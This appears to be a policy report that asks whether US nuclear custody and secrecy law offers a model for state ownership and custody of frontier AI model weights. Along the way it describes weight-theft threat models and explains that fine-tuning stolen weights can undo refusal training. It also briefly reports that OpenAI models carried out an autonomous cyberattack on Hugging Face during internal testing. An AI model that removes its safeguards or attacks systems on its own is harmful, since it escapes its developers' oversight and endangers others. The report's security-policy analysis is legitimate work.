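# Nuclear custody as a model for state ownership of frontier AI weights

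## What is being compared: nuclear weapons material and AI model weights

Since 1946 the United States has kept nuclear weapons, and the materials and knowledge that go into them, under special rules about who may own them, know about them or go near them. Some people in AI policy want the government to have similar control over *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes calls, from Washington to Silicon Valley, for a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In such a scheme, the government would above all have to guard a computer file containing the *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with modest code and enough chips run the model.

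Some experts believe that frontier AI models could soon rival nuclear weapons in strategic importance. Even if they are right, that does not show that rules written for plutonium would stop someone from stealing a file of model weights.

### What weights are and why anyone would steal them

A large language model is a long calculation. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A computer multiplies and adds using billions or trillions of stored numbers, called *weights*, to compute a probability for each token that might come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The *architecture* is the plan that specifies what each weight multiplies, and it is tiny compared with the weights.

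Training produces the weights. They begin as random values. The developer's computers take a passage of text, have the model guess each next token, and measure the error as a single number, the loss $L$. They then move every weight $w$ slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the derivative measures how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. After enough repetitions over enough text, the guesses become good. Nobody chooses the final values, and they can't be worked out from the architecture without repeating the training.

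A frontier AI model is expensive to train but cheap to run. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model of that generation costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thousandth of GPT-4's training cost would buy more than fifteen billion tokens of output, or roughly twelve billion words. These models date from 2023 and prices have changed since, but a gap like this between training and running costs makes the weights worth stealing.

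According to RAND, a thief who has the weight file needs only chips to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, because many employees need to know it, one engineer can memorise it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer, since an ordinary weight file contains no licence to renew and the calculation does not depend on the company's servers.

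Ordinary customers reach a frontier model through the developer's servers, where the company can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without these controls, so the developer loses its say over how they use it.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, but this safeguard probably would not survive a theft. Training on examples of refusals adjusts the same weights that the model's other abilities depend on. Anyone who has the weights can adjust them again by training on examples in which the model complies, for far less than the original training cost. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, notes that this could "undo" refusal training. Even a safeguard that no user could talk the model out of would therefore fail if the weights were stolen.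 The same weakness affects *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports.

A leak also cannot be undone, because no one can confirm that every copy of a file has been deleted. RAND counts at least one such leak, and perhaps two, of a model that was at the frontier at the time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Because copies cannot be recalled, guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights, so the custody question does not apply to open-weight models.

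The size of a model's weights gives some protection against theft, mainly when the defender limits how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Sending that much data out takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. AI Frontiers notes that copying the file is trivial for someone with unthrottled access to it.

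RAND sorts possible thieves, from hobbyists to governments, into five classes by resources, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale. An amateur has a few days and up to $1,000. A criminal syndicate can assign ten professionals for several months with up to $1 million. Insiders are in the same class as syndicates because, although they have less money and skill, they start with access. A leading foreign intelligence service can assign a hundred people for a year with up to $10 million, and the top few countries can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. For a handful of top-priority targets, those countries can assign a thousand people and spend years and up to $1 billion. An intruder can now also be an AI model. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models carried out an autonomous cyberattack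 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing in July 2026.

### The American nuclear system in outline

The Manhattan Project was an Army programme that employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. The scientists at its Los Alamos laboratory lived on site behind fences, and the authorities monitored their contact with the outside world. After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a new civilian agency, the *Atomic Energy Commission*, in charge of what the Army had built. The Commission took over at the start of 1947 and lasted until the mid-1970s. According to the Health Physics Society's *atomic energy commission* entry, the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 transferred its work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and to an agency that is now part of the Department of Energy.

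Congress gave the Commission ownership of the country's fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that later law calls *special nuclear material*. Private firms worked with this material but did not own it.

Knowledge has its own legal class, *Restricted Data*, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of the material for them. Everything in the class is secret unless the government has declassified it, even if no official has marked it secret. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it or writes it down.

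Sites that hold nuclear weapons material use *material accounting* as well as fences, guards and alarms. They measure their stocks of plutonium and uranium, record every transfer and check the stocks against the records, so that a loss shows up as a discrepancy.

Other rules apply to the people who work inside the site. Staff need a security clearance, which requires a background investigation. Under the *two-person rule*, no one may be alone with the most sensitive items or act on them alone. From the 1960s, many weapons also had a *permissive action link*, a coded lock that prevents arming without a code held by someone else at another location.

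### Knowledge, material and weapon

These controls protect three different things. Secrecy law protects knowledge, which people can carry in their heads. Guards and inventory records protect nuclear material, which is heavy, scarce and countable. Coded locks protect finished weapons, which anyone who had them could otherwise use. A weight file has something in common with each, and the specific similarities matter because a control that works on one may not work on another.

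The weights file is like knowledge in that a thief can take a perfect copy and leave the original in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them. But no one can memorise two terabytes or pass them on in conversation. The AI industry's closer counterpart to bomb physics is *algorithmic insights*, their paper's term for the techniques and design know-how behind better models. Some of the most valuable are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, whereas a company can keep its weights on a small number of secured servers.

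A criminal case from the autumn of 2026 illustrates the difference between targeting a lab's knowledge and targeting its model weights. The complaint, described in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), alleges that an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, where meetings often covered proprietary research and product plans. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, quotes the company as saying it had no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights. If the complaint is right, the engineer was trying to obtain knowledge, and more secure storage for the weights would not have prevented the attempt.

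Frontier model weights resemble nuclear weapons material in that both are hard to produce. For most countries that wanted a crude bomb, the main obstacle was getting the plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes industrial-scale reactors or enrichment plants, rather than designing the weapon. Weights likewise come out of very large and costly installations, and a thief who gets them skips that stage entirely. But nuclear accounting relies on stolen material being missing from the owner's inventory, whereas a thief can copy a weight file and leave the original in place.

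To a thief, model weights most closely resemble a finished weapon. Plutonium still has to be machined and built into a bomb, while a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it. Stolen know-how helps only a thief with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, but such a thief can keep using it for successive generations of models. The comparison with a weapon is still loose, because a warhead explodes once, while one weight file can run in as many copies as the thief has chips for. A warhead can also deter from inside a bunker, whereas commercial weights make money by running all day on servers that take requests from the internet. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that there is currently no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights.

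Scholars disagree about how far the nuclear comparison holds in general. For custody, it seems more useful to ask which property of nuclear material each control relies on, and whether weights share it. Guards and gates rely on the material being kept in few places, which is also possible for weights. Accounting relies on theft leaving a shortage, but weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the originals in place.

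### The question

Nuclear law also separates three powers that people often group together as "ownership". *Title* is legal ownership of a thing, whoever physically holds it. *Custody* is physical possession together with the duty to guard. *Control of use* is the power to decide who may use the thing, and for what. A government could take title to a model's weights and leave the file on the company's servers, which would not change how the file is secured. Under *state custody*, the government or a contractor acting for it holds and guards the weights.

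In this report, theft means copying weights to machines outside the custodian's control. Unauthorised use means running or altering the model on the custodian's own machines without permission. An employee who secretly switches off the safeguards for a friend, for example, commits unauthorised use rather than theft, and a two-person rule is meant to prevent this.

In *distillation*, a rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the original's ability without obtaining the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency in accusing China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, through millions of exchanges, CyberScoop reported. Moving the weights into a government vault would not stop distillation if the public could still query the model.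 A government that also controlled use could block the queries, but doing so would cut off customers too.

No custodian can bring the risk to zero, so the question is whether putting frontier weights under state custody comparable to the nuclear kind would make theft or unauthorised use less likely than leaving them with the companies that trained them. Those companies are the realistic alternative to state custody, and their security teams may be good or bad and may improve.

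## Ownership, possession and control under the Atomic Energy Acts

American nuclear law has always divided powers over nuclear material and plants among different parties. Even under its strictest law, passed in 1946, Congress let private companies run the government's plutonium plants and let laboratories and hospitals hold small amounts of government material. Later it let private firms own the material. These arrangements divide title, custody and control of use in different ways. They also involve a fourth power, *access*, which is permission for a particular person to see or handle the material, so a guard can have custody of a vault without having access to its contents.

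### What the government took in 1946

Under section 4 of the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, only the Atomic Energy Commission could own a plant that produced fissionable material. The one exception was research equipment that the Commission judged too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time.

The Commission could pay contractors to run the plants and produce material in them. One contractor, General Electric, ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for nearly two decades after the war. Every such contract had to forbid unauthorised subcontracting, allow frequent inspections by Commission staff and bind the company to the Commission's security rules. The company also had to promise in writing not to let anyone see secret nuclear data until the FBI had investigated that person and the Commission had approved their access.

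At Hanford, the government owned the reactors and the plutonium, while General Electric's employees had day-to-day custody of both. The President decided at least once a year how much material the Commission's plants should make. Access to the secrets depended on an FBI investigation.

Section 5 gave the Commission "all right, title, and interest" in fissionable material under US jurisdiction, including material not yet made. Anyone who already owned some, or who lawfully made some in privately funded research, was entitled to just compensation. The Commission could let such a person keep the material without owning it. It could also distribute its own stock for research, for medical treatment or to licensed users, and Congress told it to supply enough for independent research to be widespread. Natural uranium could still be privately owned, although transferring it required a licence, so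 state title began only once someone had enriched the uranium or turned it into plutonium.

No applicant could receive enough fissionable material to build a bomb. The Commission also had to take material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material for something other than the stated purpose.

The limit on quantity made private possession much easier to tolerate, because a university could lose its few grams of plutonium without giving anyone enough for a weapon. Model weights cannot be limited in this way, because part of a weight file will not run as the original model and a complete copy is the whole model. A government could let companies hold only less capable models, but that would limit capability rather than quantity.

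Government title added less control than one might expect, because Section 5 separately banned anyone from possessing or transferring fissionable material without the Commission's authorisation, and that ban would have bound a private owner too. Title probably helped mainly when the government wanted its material back, since it could reclaim its own property without having to buy it.

Taking title also cost the government little in 1946, because the Army's wartime programme already owned nearly all the material and the plants. Companies own the weights of the leading American AI models, so the government would have to compensate them if it took title by a similar law.

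Congress treated knowledge differently from material, restricting who could own or publish ideas without taking title to them itself. It imposed secrecy and abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or nuclear weapons, and it compensated the patent holders.

### How the government gave up title

Congress rewrote the law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* so that private companies could own and run reactors, but it still declared government title to all special nuclear material in the country "essential to the common defense and security". A power company could therefore own its reactor but not the fuel inside it. In effect, the Commission leased out the fuel. It issued licences to possess the material, usually charged for its use, and had to make it a condition of every licence that title stayed with the United States at all times.

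Licences gave the government other powers. The Commission could refuse one to any company it believed was under foreign ownership or control, and the individuals who worked a reactor's controls needed their own licences. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, enter a plant, take back the material or order the plant to operate. It then had to pay for any damage.

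The 1946 limit on quantity could not remain after this change, because the fuel in a large power reactor contains far more fissile material than a bomb does. Under the new wording, the Commission had to distribute material on terms such that no user "will be permitted to construct an atomic weapon". This replaced a limit on how much material a holder could have with a limit on what the holder could do with it. Enforcing the new limit requires monitoring the holder, whereas a university with too little plutonium for a bomb cannot build one even if nobody monitors it. Rules for companies that hold model weights would also have to depend on monitoring.

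The government kept title to nuclear material for another ten years. President Lyndon Johnson, in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), described the ownership requirement as "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised that government control of the material would continue. Congress put the same promise in section 20 of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964), which provided that nothing in the act reduced the government's existing authority to regulate nuclear material and plants.

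According to the Atomic Energy Commission's (1965) annual report for 1964, private ownership became legal at once, and power companies had until the middle of 1973 to buy the fuel they were leasing or return it. From 1969 the Commission could enrich customers' uranium for a fee. The Commission also gave a financial reason for the change, which was that continued government ownership of reactor fuel might have tied up three or four billion dollars by 1980.

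In 1964, only ten years after calling state title essential, Congress stopped requiring it even for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Congress evidently thought that licensing and inspection could protect these materials without it. This does not prove that state title never protected anything, because commercial pressure and public spending had a lot to do with the change, and most power-reactor fuel is enriched too little to make a bomb.

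### Who holds the dangerous material now

The government still owns the weapons laboratories and hires contractors to run them. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, belongs to the Department of Energy. The University of California ran it until 2006. Since 2018 the operator has been Triad National Security, a company the university formed with Texas A&M and the research organisation Battelle. Triad employs most of the people who work there, but the government owns the buildings and the nuclear material, and federal officials set the security rules.

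In 1964, the Atomic Energy Commission chose Battelle to run the research laboratories at Hanford. The Commission agreed to let Battelle do private work in the government's facilities, as long as that work was compatible with the Commission's own programmes. An AI company that ran a government-owned data centre would presumably want a similar clause, so that it could keep serving paying customers from the same machines.

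Private plants also hold weapons-usable uranium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses two of them, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, to possess large amounts of this highly enriched uranium, which they make into fuel for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. BWX Technologies owns both sites and is responsible for guarding them, while the Commission writes the security requirements and carries out inspections.

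Los Alamos counts as state custody because the contractor holds the material on the government's behalf, while the naval fuel plant at Erwin counts as private custody under a licence. The practical difference is limited, since the uranium for naval fuel comes from government stocks and returns to the government as fuel, and at both sites company employees handle the material under federal rules.

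The state could therefore take custody of model weights without replacing a company's engineers with civil servants. The same engineers might work in a government building, with federal clearances and federal inspectors. The added protection against theft would depend on what the rules require and how well they are enforced, and a strict licence could impose many of the same rules on a private site.

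### Civilians, soldiers and the bomb

Finished weapons raised a different question, whether the people who would use them should also hold them. On 13 July 1945, three days before the first nuclear test, an Army general gave Louis Slotin, the scientist in charge of assembling the nuclear parts, a signed receipt for the plutonium that the test would consume. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) treats this receipt as the first transfer of a weapon's nuclear components. The argument over who should hold the weapons then went on for more than twenty years.

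The 1946 Act transferred the stockpile from the Army to the civilian Commission, though the President could order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The Act has no provision on who may order a weapon's use. The President and the Bomb, in the reference website entry *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, explains that the Commission kept almost the whole stockpile under President Truman because of fear that the military would use the weapons prematurely. An officer who wanted to start a nuclear war without orders would first have had to get the bombs from the Commission.

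The armed forces wanted the weapons back almost immediately. In May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the services in dealings with the Commission, proposed a six-part definition of custody that did not include deciding to use a weapon. The custodian would account for the weapons, protect them in storage, inspect them, repair them, and make them available for training and for scientific study.

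The services argued that troops could not rely on weapons they had never handled, and that splitting control of a single function between two authorities would probably cause confusion. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after, and that skilled civilians who inspected them would also find ways to improve them. He thought a good procedure for emergency transfers would be enough. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, refused to give way, and in July 1948 Truman sided with him, calling custody of atomic weapons "the proper function of the civil authorities".

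In practice, civilian custody of the weapons was already weak. At Baker, a permanent storage site, the Commission had eleven employees and the military about 500, including two bomb-assembly teams of 77 men each and roughly 200 security personnel. The soldiers inspected and maintained the weapons under the Commission's supervision. According to the Department of Defense history, at least one member of the Commission considered its custody "an empty concept".

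That may be too harsh, because the design of the early bombs let the civilians keep an essential part. The nuclear core was a separate capsule, which a crew inserted before use. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the military store bombs without their capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the Commission kept the capsules in the United States. Without them, commanders overseas could not set off a nuclear explosion. Truman weakened this safeguard in 1951 by sending a small number of capsules to Guam in Air Force custody. His successor, Eisenhower, released many more starting in 1953.

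In 1955 Eisenhower tried a compromise. The military could have custody of smaller weapons, but the Commission would keep those with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, even when they were on military bases. The Commission posted civilian custodians to bomber bases and ships. Except in emergencies, nobody could insert a capsule into one of these weapons unless the custodian approved and was present.

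The arrangement worked badly. Civilians had to travel with the capsules on supply flights. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson complained that a civilian's presence on a warship could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying, even with a cover story. A practice alert in June 1955 had also shown potentially serious delays in moving weapons from the Commission to the military.

From 1956 the two agencies dealt with the problem by appointing military commanders as the Commission's custodians. The commander of a bomber base held the largest bombs on behalf of the Commission, a civilian agency, and would also send out the aircraft to drop them. The Commission still had custody on paper, but because one officer filled both roles, the arrangement could hardly stop that officer from misusing the bombs.

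In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the military custody of every weapon it had deployed, roughly four-fifths of the stockpile. The stockpile had grown from about 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000. By 1966 the Commission expected to keep only about 1,800 weapons, some 6 percent of the total, and these were already in military storage sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring these to the military too, which would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson agreed in February 1967, and the Commission and the Defense Department signed the agreement that March.

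The old check became impractical once warheads sat on missiles that crews might have to launch within minutes, because the Commission could not keep a civilian beside each one without slowing the launch. The President still controlled the use of the weapons and could order it directly or delegate the authority beforehand, as Eisenhower did in 1956 for the air defence of the United States. Coded locks later served some of the capsule's purpose.

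This dispute was about unauthorised use. It is poor evidence about theft, because soldiers guarded the sites both during the Commission's custody and afterwards. The separation did protect against a disobedient commander for as long as civilians held a part that the weapon needed. It also caused delay, which would matter even more for a commercial AI model that answers requests all day. A second party could not approve each answer, but it could more easily approve rare acts, such as copying the weights to another site or removing a safeguard.

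### The four powers applied to a weight file

A government could take any of these powers over frontier weights and leave the others with the company. The last column of the table describes a case in which it takes only title.

| Power | Nuclear example | For a weight file | If the state owns the file but the company runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The government owned all fissionable material from 1946 to 1964 | The right to sell, license or recall the weights | The state has it |
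| Custody | Contractors hold plutonium at government laboratories; a licensed firm holds uranium at Erwin | Running the machines that store the file, and stopping copies from leaving | The company has it |
| Control of use | The President decides whether anyone may use a weapon | Deciding who may query the model, and whether anyone may retrain it | The company decides from day to day, within any limits the state sets |
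| Access | Staff need an investigation and official approval before they see secret data | Deciding which employees and AI agents can read or change the file | The company decides, unless the state requires clearances |

In this case the file is no harder to steal than before, because an intruder who takes over an engineer's account can still copy it. As the legal owner, the state can now set conditions on the file, as the Commission did with leased reactor fuel. It can also demand the file back, although this is less useful than it was with uranium because the company may keep copies.

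The law would also have to define what the state owns. Developers keep retraining and compressing their models, and each result is a new file. Congress faced a similar problem in 1946 and extended state title to material that people produced later, including anything "artificially enriched" by plutonium or enriched uranium. Without a comparable rule for weights, the government might own the original file while the company owned the version that customers use.

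A disagreement from 1960 offers a test of who has custody. The United States was supplying warheads for allied forces in Europe, but the law required it to keep custody of them. According to the Department of Defense history, this meant keeping enough control that obtaining a weapon without authorisation would take "an act of force". For weapons that could be readied more slowly, an American custodian could keep the capsule or the arming plug until the order came. Custody was harder to determine when an allied fighter waited on alert with an American weapon already attached. Representative Chet Holifield thought the United States lost custody once the plane took off, while Senator Clinton Anderson thought custody became joint as soon as the weapon was loaded. The State and Defense departments disagreed with both.

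A company whose engineers can copy the weights in their ordinary work has custody under the "act of force" test, no matter who owns the file. The state would have custody only if the company could run the model but could not take a copy without breaking in. For example, government staff might control every route for data out of the building. That would make theft harder whether or not the state also owned the weights.

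In 1951 the military chiefs complained that divided responsibility for storing and securing the nuclear stockpile was harming the country. They wanted the weapons for themselves, but their complaint had merit, and it also applies to partial state control of AI weights. If someone stole state-owned weights from a company's servers, the government could blame the company's security and the company could blame the government's rules.

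## Secrecy from the moment of creation: the "born secret" doctrine

Ownership and custody control things that someone can lock up. American law controls what people know about the bomb through secrecy, which applies no matter who owns the information or where it came from. A student who works out a bomb design alone, from library books, has produced something the law treats as secret. Some proposals would apply a similar rule to AI model weights or the research behind them.

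### Restricted Data and ordinary secrets

In the 1954 Act, the U.S. Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material; or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. Information is covered because of its subject, regardless of who discovered it or whether its release would do harm.

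Officials consider potential harm only when deciding what to declassify. The 1946 Act let the Atomic Energy Commission release data only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence and security. By 1954 private companies needed technical information to build reactors, and Congress relaxed the test to allow publication that posed no "undue risk". Much nuclear information eventually became public as a result.

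Most government secrets, by contrast, are classified under an executive order, and nothing is secret until an authorised official decides that it meets the order's criteria. The system normally covers only information that the government owns or controls. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, points out that information can be Restricted Data without an official decision or any connection with the government. The statute lets officials release Restricted Data but gives them no power to place information in that category.

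The first draft of the 1946 law was narrower. Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced it in December 1945, wanted to leave basic nuclear science free and restrict only the related technical information. According to Quist, the two proved difficult to separate. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada broke in early 1946, while Congress was still debating, and the final law covered both basic science and technical information.

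The law allows a private person to produce Restricted Data but forbids passing it to anyone without authorisation. Quist notes that people without a security clearance could even lose the right to possess what they had written themselves. In 1998 a Department of Energy regulation made classification less automatic by requiring the Secretary of Energy or the deputy to decide, personally and in writing, before privately produced information could count as Restricted Data. The Secretary first did this in June 2001, for information about a method of separating isotopes with lasers. It is not obvious how the regulation fits the statute, which requires no such decision.

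### The Progressive case

For three decades the government got private parties to comply mostly by asking them. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to give up private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and they did.

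In 1979 a magazine called *The Progressive* refused to withhold an article explaining how to build a hydrogen bomb. Its writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how he used publicly available information but combined it in a way that revealed an idea few people knew.

The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger came from concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In effect, it claimed that public facts could become secret when someone combined them.

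A court order that forbids publication in advance is a *prior restraint*, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction, which banned publication while the case continued. The Atomic Energy Act's main rule against disclosure applies to people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. Zhang and Henderson observe that the judge seems to have assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" this once the government had shown that the article could do harm.

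Essentially the same information then appeared elsewhere. The government dropped its lawsuit, the injunction ended, and no court gave a final ruling on whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress nuclear information that a private person worked out independently. Quist knows of no other case in which the government sued a private party for refusing to comply. The doctrine's power over private citizens therefore rests largely on one temporary order, which binds no other court.

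The injunction delayed publication in one magazine, but it could not stop other people from putting the same facts together. The lawsuit may have helped them, because it showed that Morland's article was accurate enough to worry the government.

John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, had already made a similar point in 1976 by designing an atomic bomb on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. Nobody built the device, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Phillips wanted to show that an ordinary physics student could design a bomb, and that the government therefore needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. If he was right, secrecy was a weaker protection than control of plutonium, because even a good design is useless without the material.

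### Models that contain nuclear secrets

A language model can combine scattered public facts, as Morland did, for anyone who asks. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if everything in the answer came from public sources. They think a court would probably hold someone liable.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that if an open-weight model contains nuclear secrets that the public can retrieve, the weights themselves might be born secret from the moment training put the information there. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. They also suggest that only the weights that hold the nuclear information might be secret. That would be hard to apply, because a model's knowledge of one subject is usually spread over many weights that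 are also used for other things.

Their distinction between open and closed models makes sense for publication but works badly for theft. A thief who takes the weight file leaves the developer's filter behind, and so gets the nuclear information as if the developer had published the weights. On this reading, a closed model's weights might become Restricted Data only after a thief had them, when it would be too late to require guards or clearances.

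The Act also covers only nuclear subjects. A model that was very good at breaking into computers or designing pathogens, but contained no secret nuclear physics, would fall outside it. A developer might be able to keep a model outside the law by removing nuclear physics from the training text, although a capable enough model might reconstruct the missing parts.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that the government could use a developer's own warnings in court to argue that the developer had reason to expect harm. They quote an October 2024 warning by the AI company Anthropic that its models were "substantially closer" to posing risks that include nuclear ones. If warnings could be used this way, the law would discourage candour, since a company that tested its models for nuclear risks and published the results would be easier to sue than one that did no testing.

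A developer would probably answer that writers combine public facts all the time, and that the government was censoring speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment's protection of speech likely covers text that people create with language models, although it gives the models themselves no rights. The government could reply, as it did in 1979, that combining the facts makes the text dangerous. That argument won a temporary order against a magazine, but no appeals court has endorsed it.

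Zhang and Henderson end up doubting that restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps. In the nuclear case, those would presumably include obtaining the plutonium that worried Phillips.

### A law that makes weights secret

Existing law would leave most frontier weights unprotected, so a government that wanted them secret would need a new rule. Congress could, for example, require secrecy for the weights of any model that was trained with more than a certain amount of computing power or that passed a certain capability test. An agency probably could not do this alone because, as Mark and Scher explain, courts expect Congress to decide such important questions.

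Such a law could be more precise than the one on Restricted Data, because a weight file is a specific object, while people can argue about whether a physics paper "concerns" the design of weapons. A training run saves many intermediate copies of the weights, and automatic secrecy would protect each one from the moment it was created. If an official had to approve secrecy for each copy, a valuable file could go without legal protection for days.

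The free-speech objection comes from a series of cases about encryption software. In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla told the government that courts might treat limits on publishing weights as limits on speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that the encryption cases do not support this view.

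The best known of them involved Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let him publish the source code, the version that people write and read, or a paper describing the program. Bernstein sued and won. An appeals court held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly did not decide about *object code*, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. The court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but the government settled before they did and let Bernstein publish.

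The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court decided that encryption source code was speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third said the same about a program for decoding DVDs but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

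Rozenshtein argues that weights resemble object code. An engineer can read and understand a short program but learns nothing from reading billions of numbers, and people mostly distribute weights so that computers can run them. Researchers can learn about a model by examining its weights, but Rozenshtein does not think this makes the weights speech. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's comparison to a padlock, which is not speech even though giving it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

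One reply is that raw scientific data is just as unreadable, and the First Amendment may protect works of scientific value. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. This answer seems stronger for a frontier model than for a small one that a researcher releases for others to study. A threshold high enough to exclude research models would avoid much of the problem. Mark and Scher also conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, though they warn that the law on software is unsettled.

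Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, although the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message. Limits on weights might also violate users' rights if they stopped people from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. But most people use models through a company's servers and never need the weights, so a law that kept the weights secret while letting the public query the model would be easier to defend than one that also blocked queries.

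A company that already keeps its weights closed has no wish to publish them, so lawsuits against a ban on publication would more likely come from developers of open-weight models. But if the law followed the nuclear pattern, every engineer at the closed company with access to the weights would need a background investigation, and foreign staff might have to stop working on models they had helped to build.

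### Secrecy for AI research

Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They look at the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for letting government agencies classify AI research, including research done outside government. They consider such classification sound policy in principle, but expect it to be much harder to defend in court than a rule about weights.

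Research papers and lectures are plainly speech. According to Mark and Scher, the First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order classifying a paper would be a classic prior restraint. To justify it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They argue that requiring a licence before a company releases a model would be easier to justify, even if courts treated the model as speech, because a licensing procedure can include safeguards for the applicant.

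Most AI research would probably fail the test for a classic prior restraint. Suppose a paper explained how to train a model with half the usual computing power. Most readers would use the method for harmless purposes. A hostile government might use it to build something dangerous, but that would take months and a lot of money. The damage might be irreparable, because no one could take the paper back, but it would hardly be immediate. Mark and Scher think the government's case may depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is a threat that meets the test.

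A law on AI research would also run into the problem that defeated McMahon's first draft. The same improvement in training can make a model better at both tutoring children and attacking computer networks, so there may be no separate set of dangerous techniques to classify.

The government could avoid much of this difficulty by getting people's consent. AI companies already keep their most valuable methods secret for commercial reasons, and employees of the nuclear weapons laboratories accept secrecy as a condition of their jobs. If the state took custody of a frontier model, it could require secrecy in the contracts of the people who worked on it. Those contracts would not bind a university group that discovered the same methods independently.

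### What secrecy law does against a thief

Under the 1954 Act, a person who acquired or passed on Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign country could face up to 20 years in prison or, if a jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death. Someone who passed it on with only "reason to believe" that it would be used for either purpose faced up to ten years. Employees and contractors who knowingly disclosed it to an unauthorised person, without such intent or belief, risked only a fine of up to $2,500.

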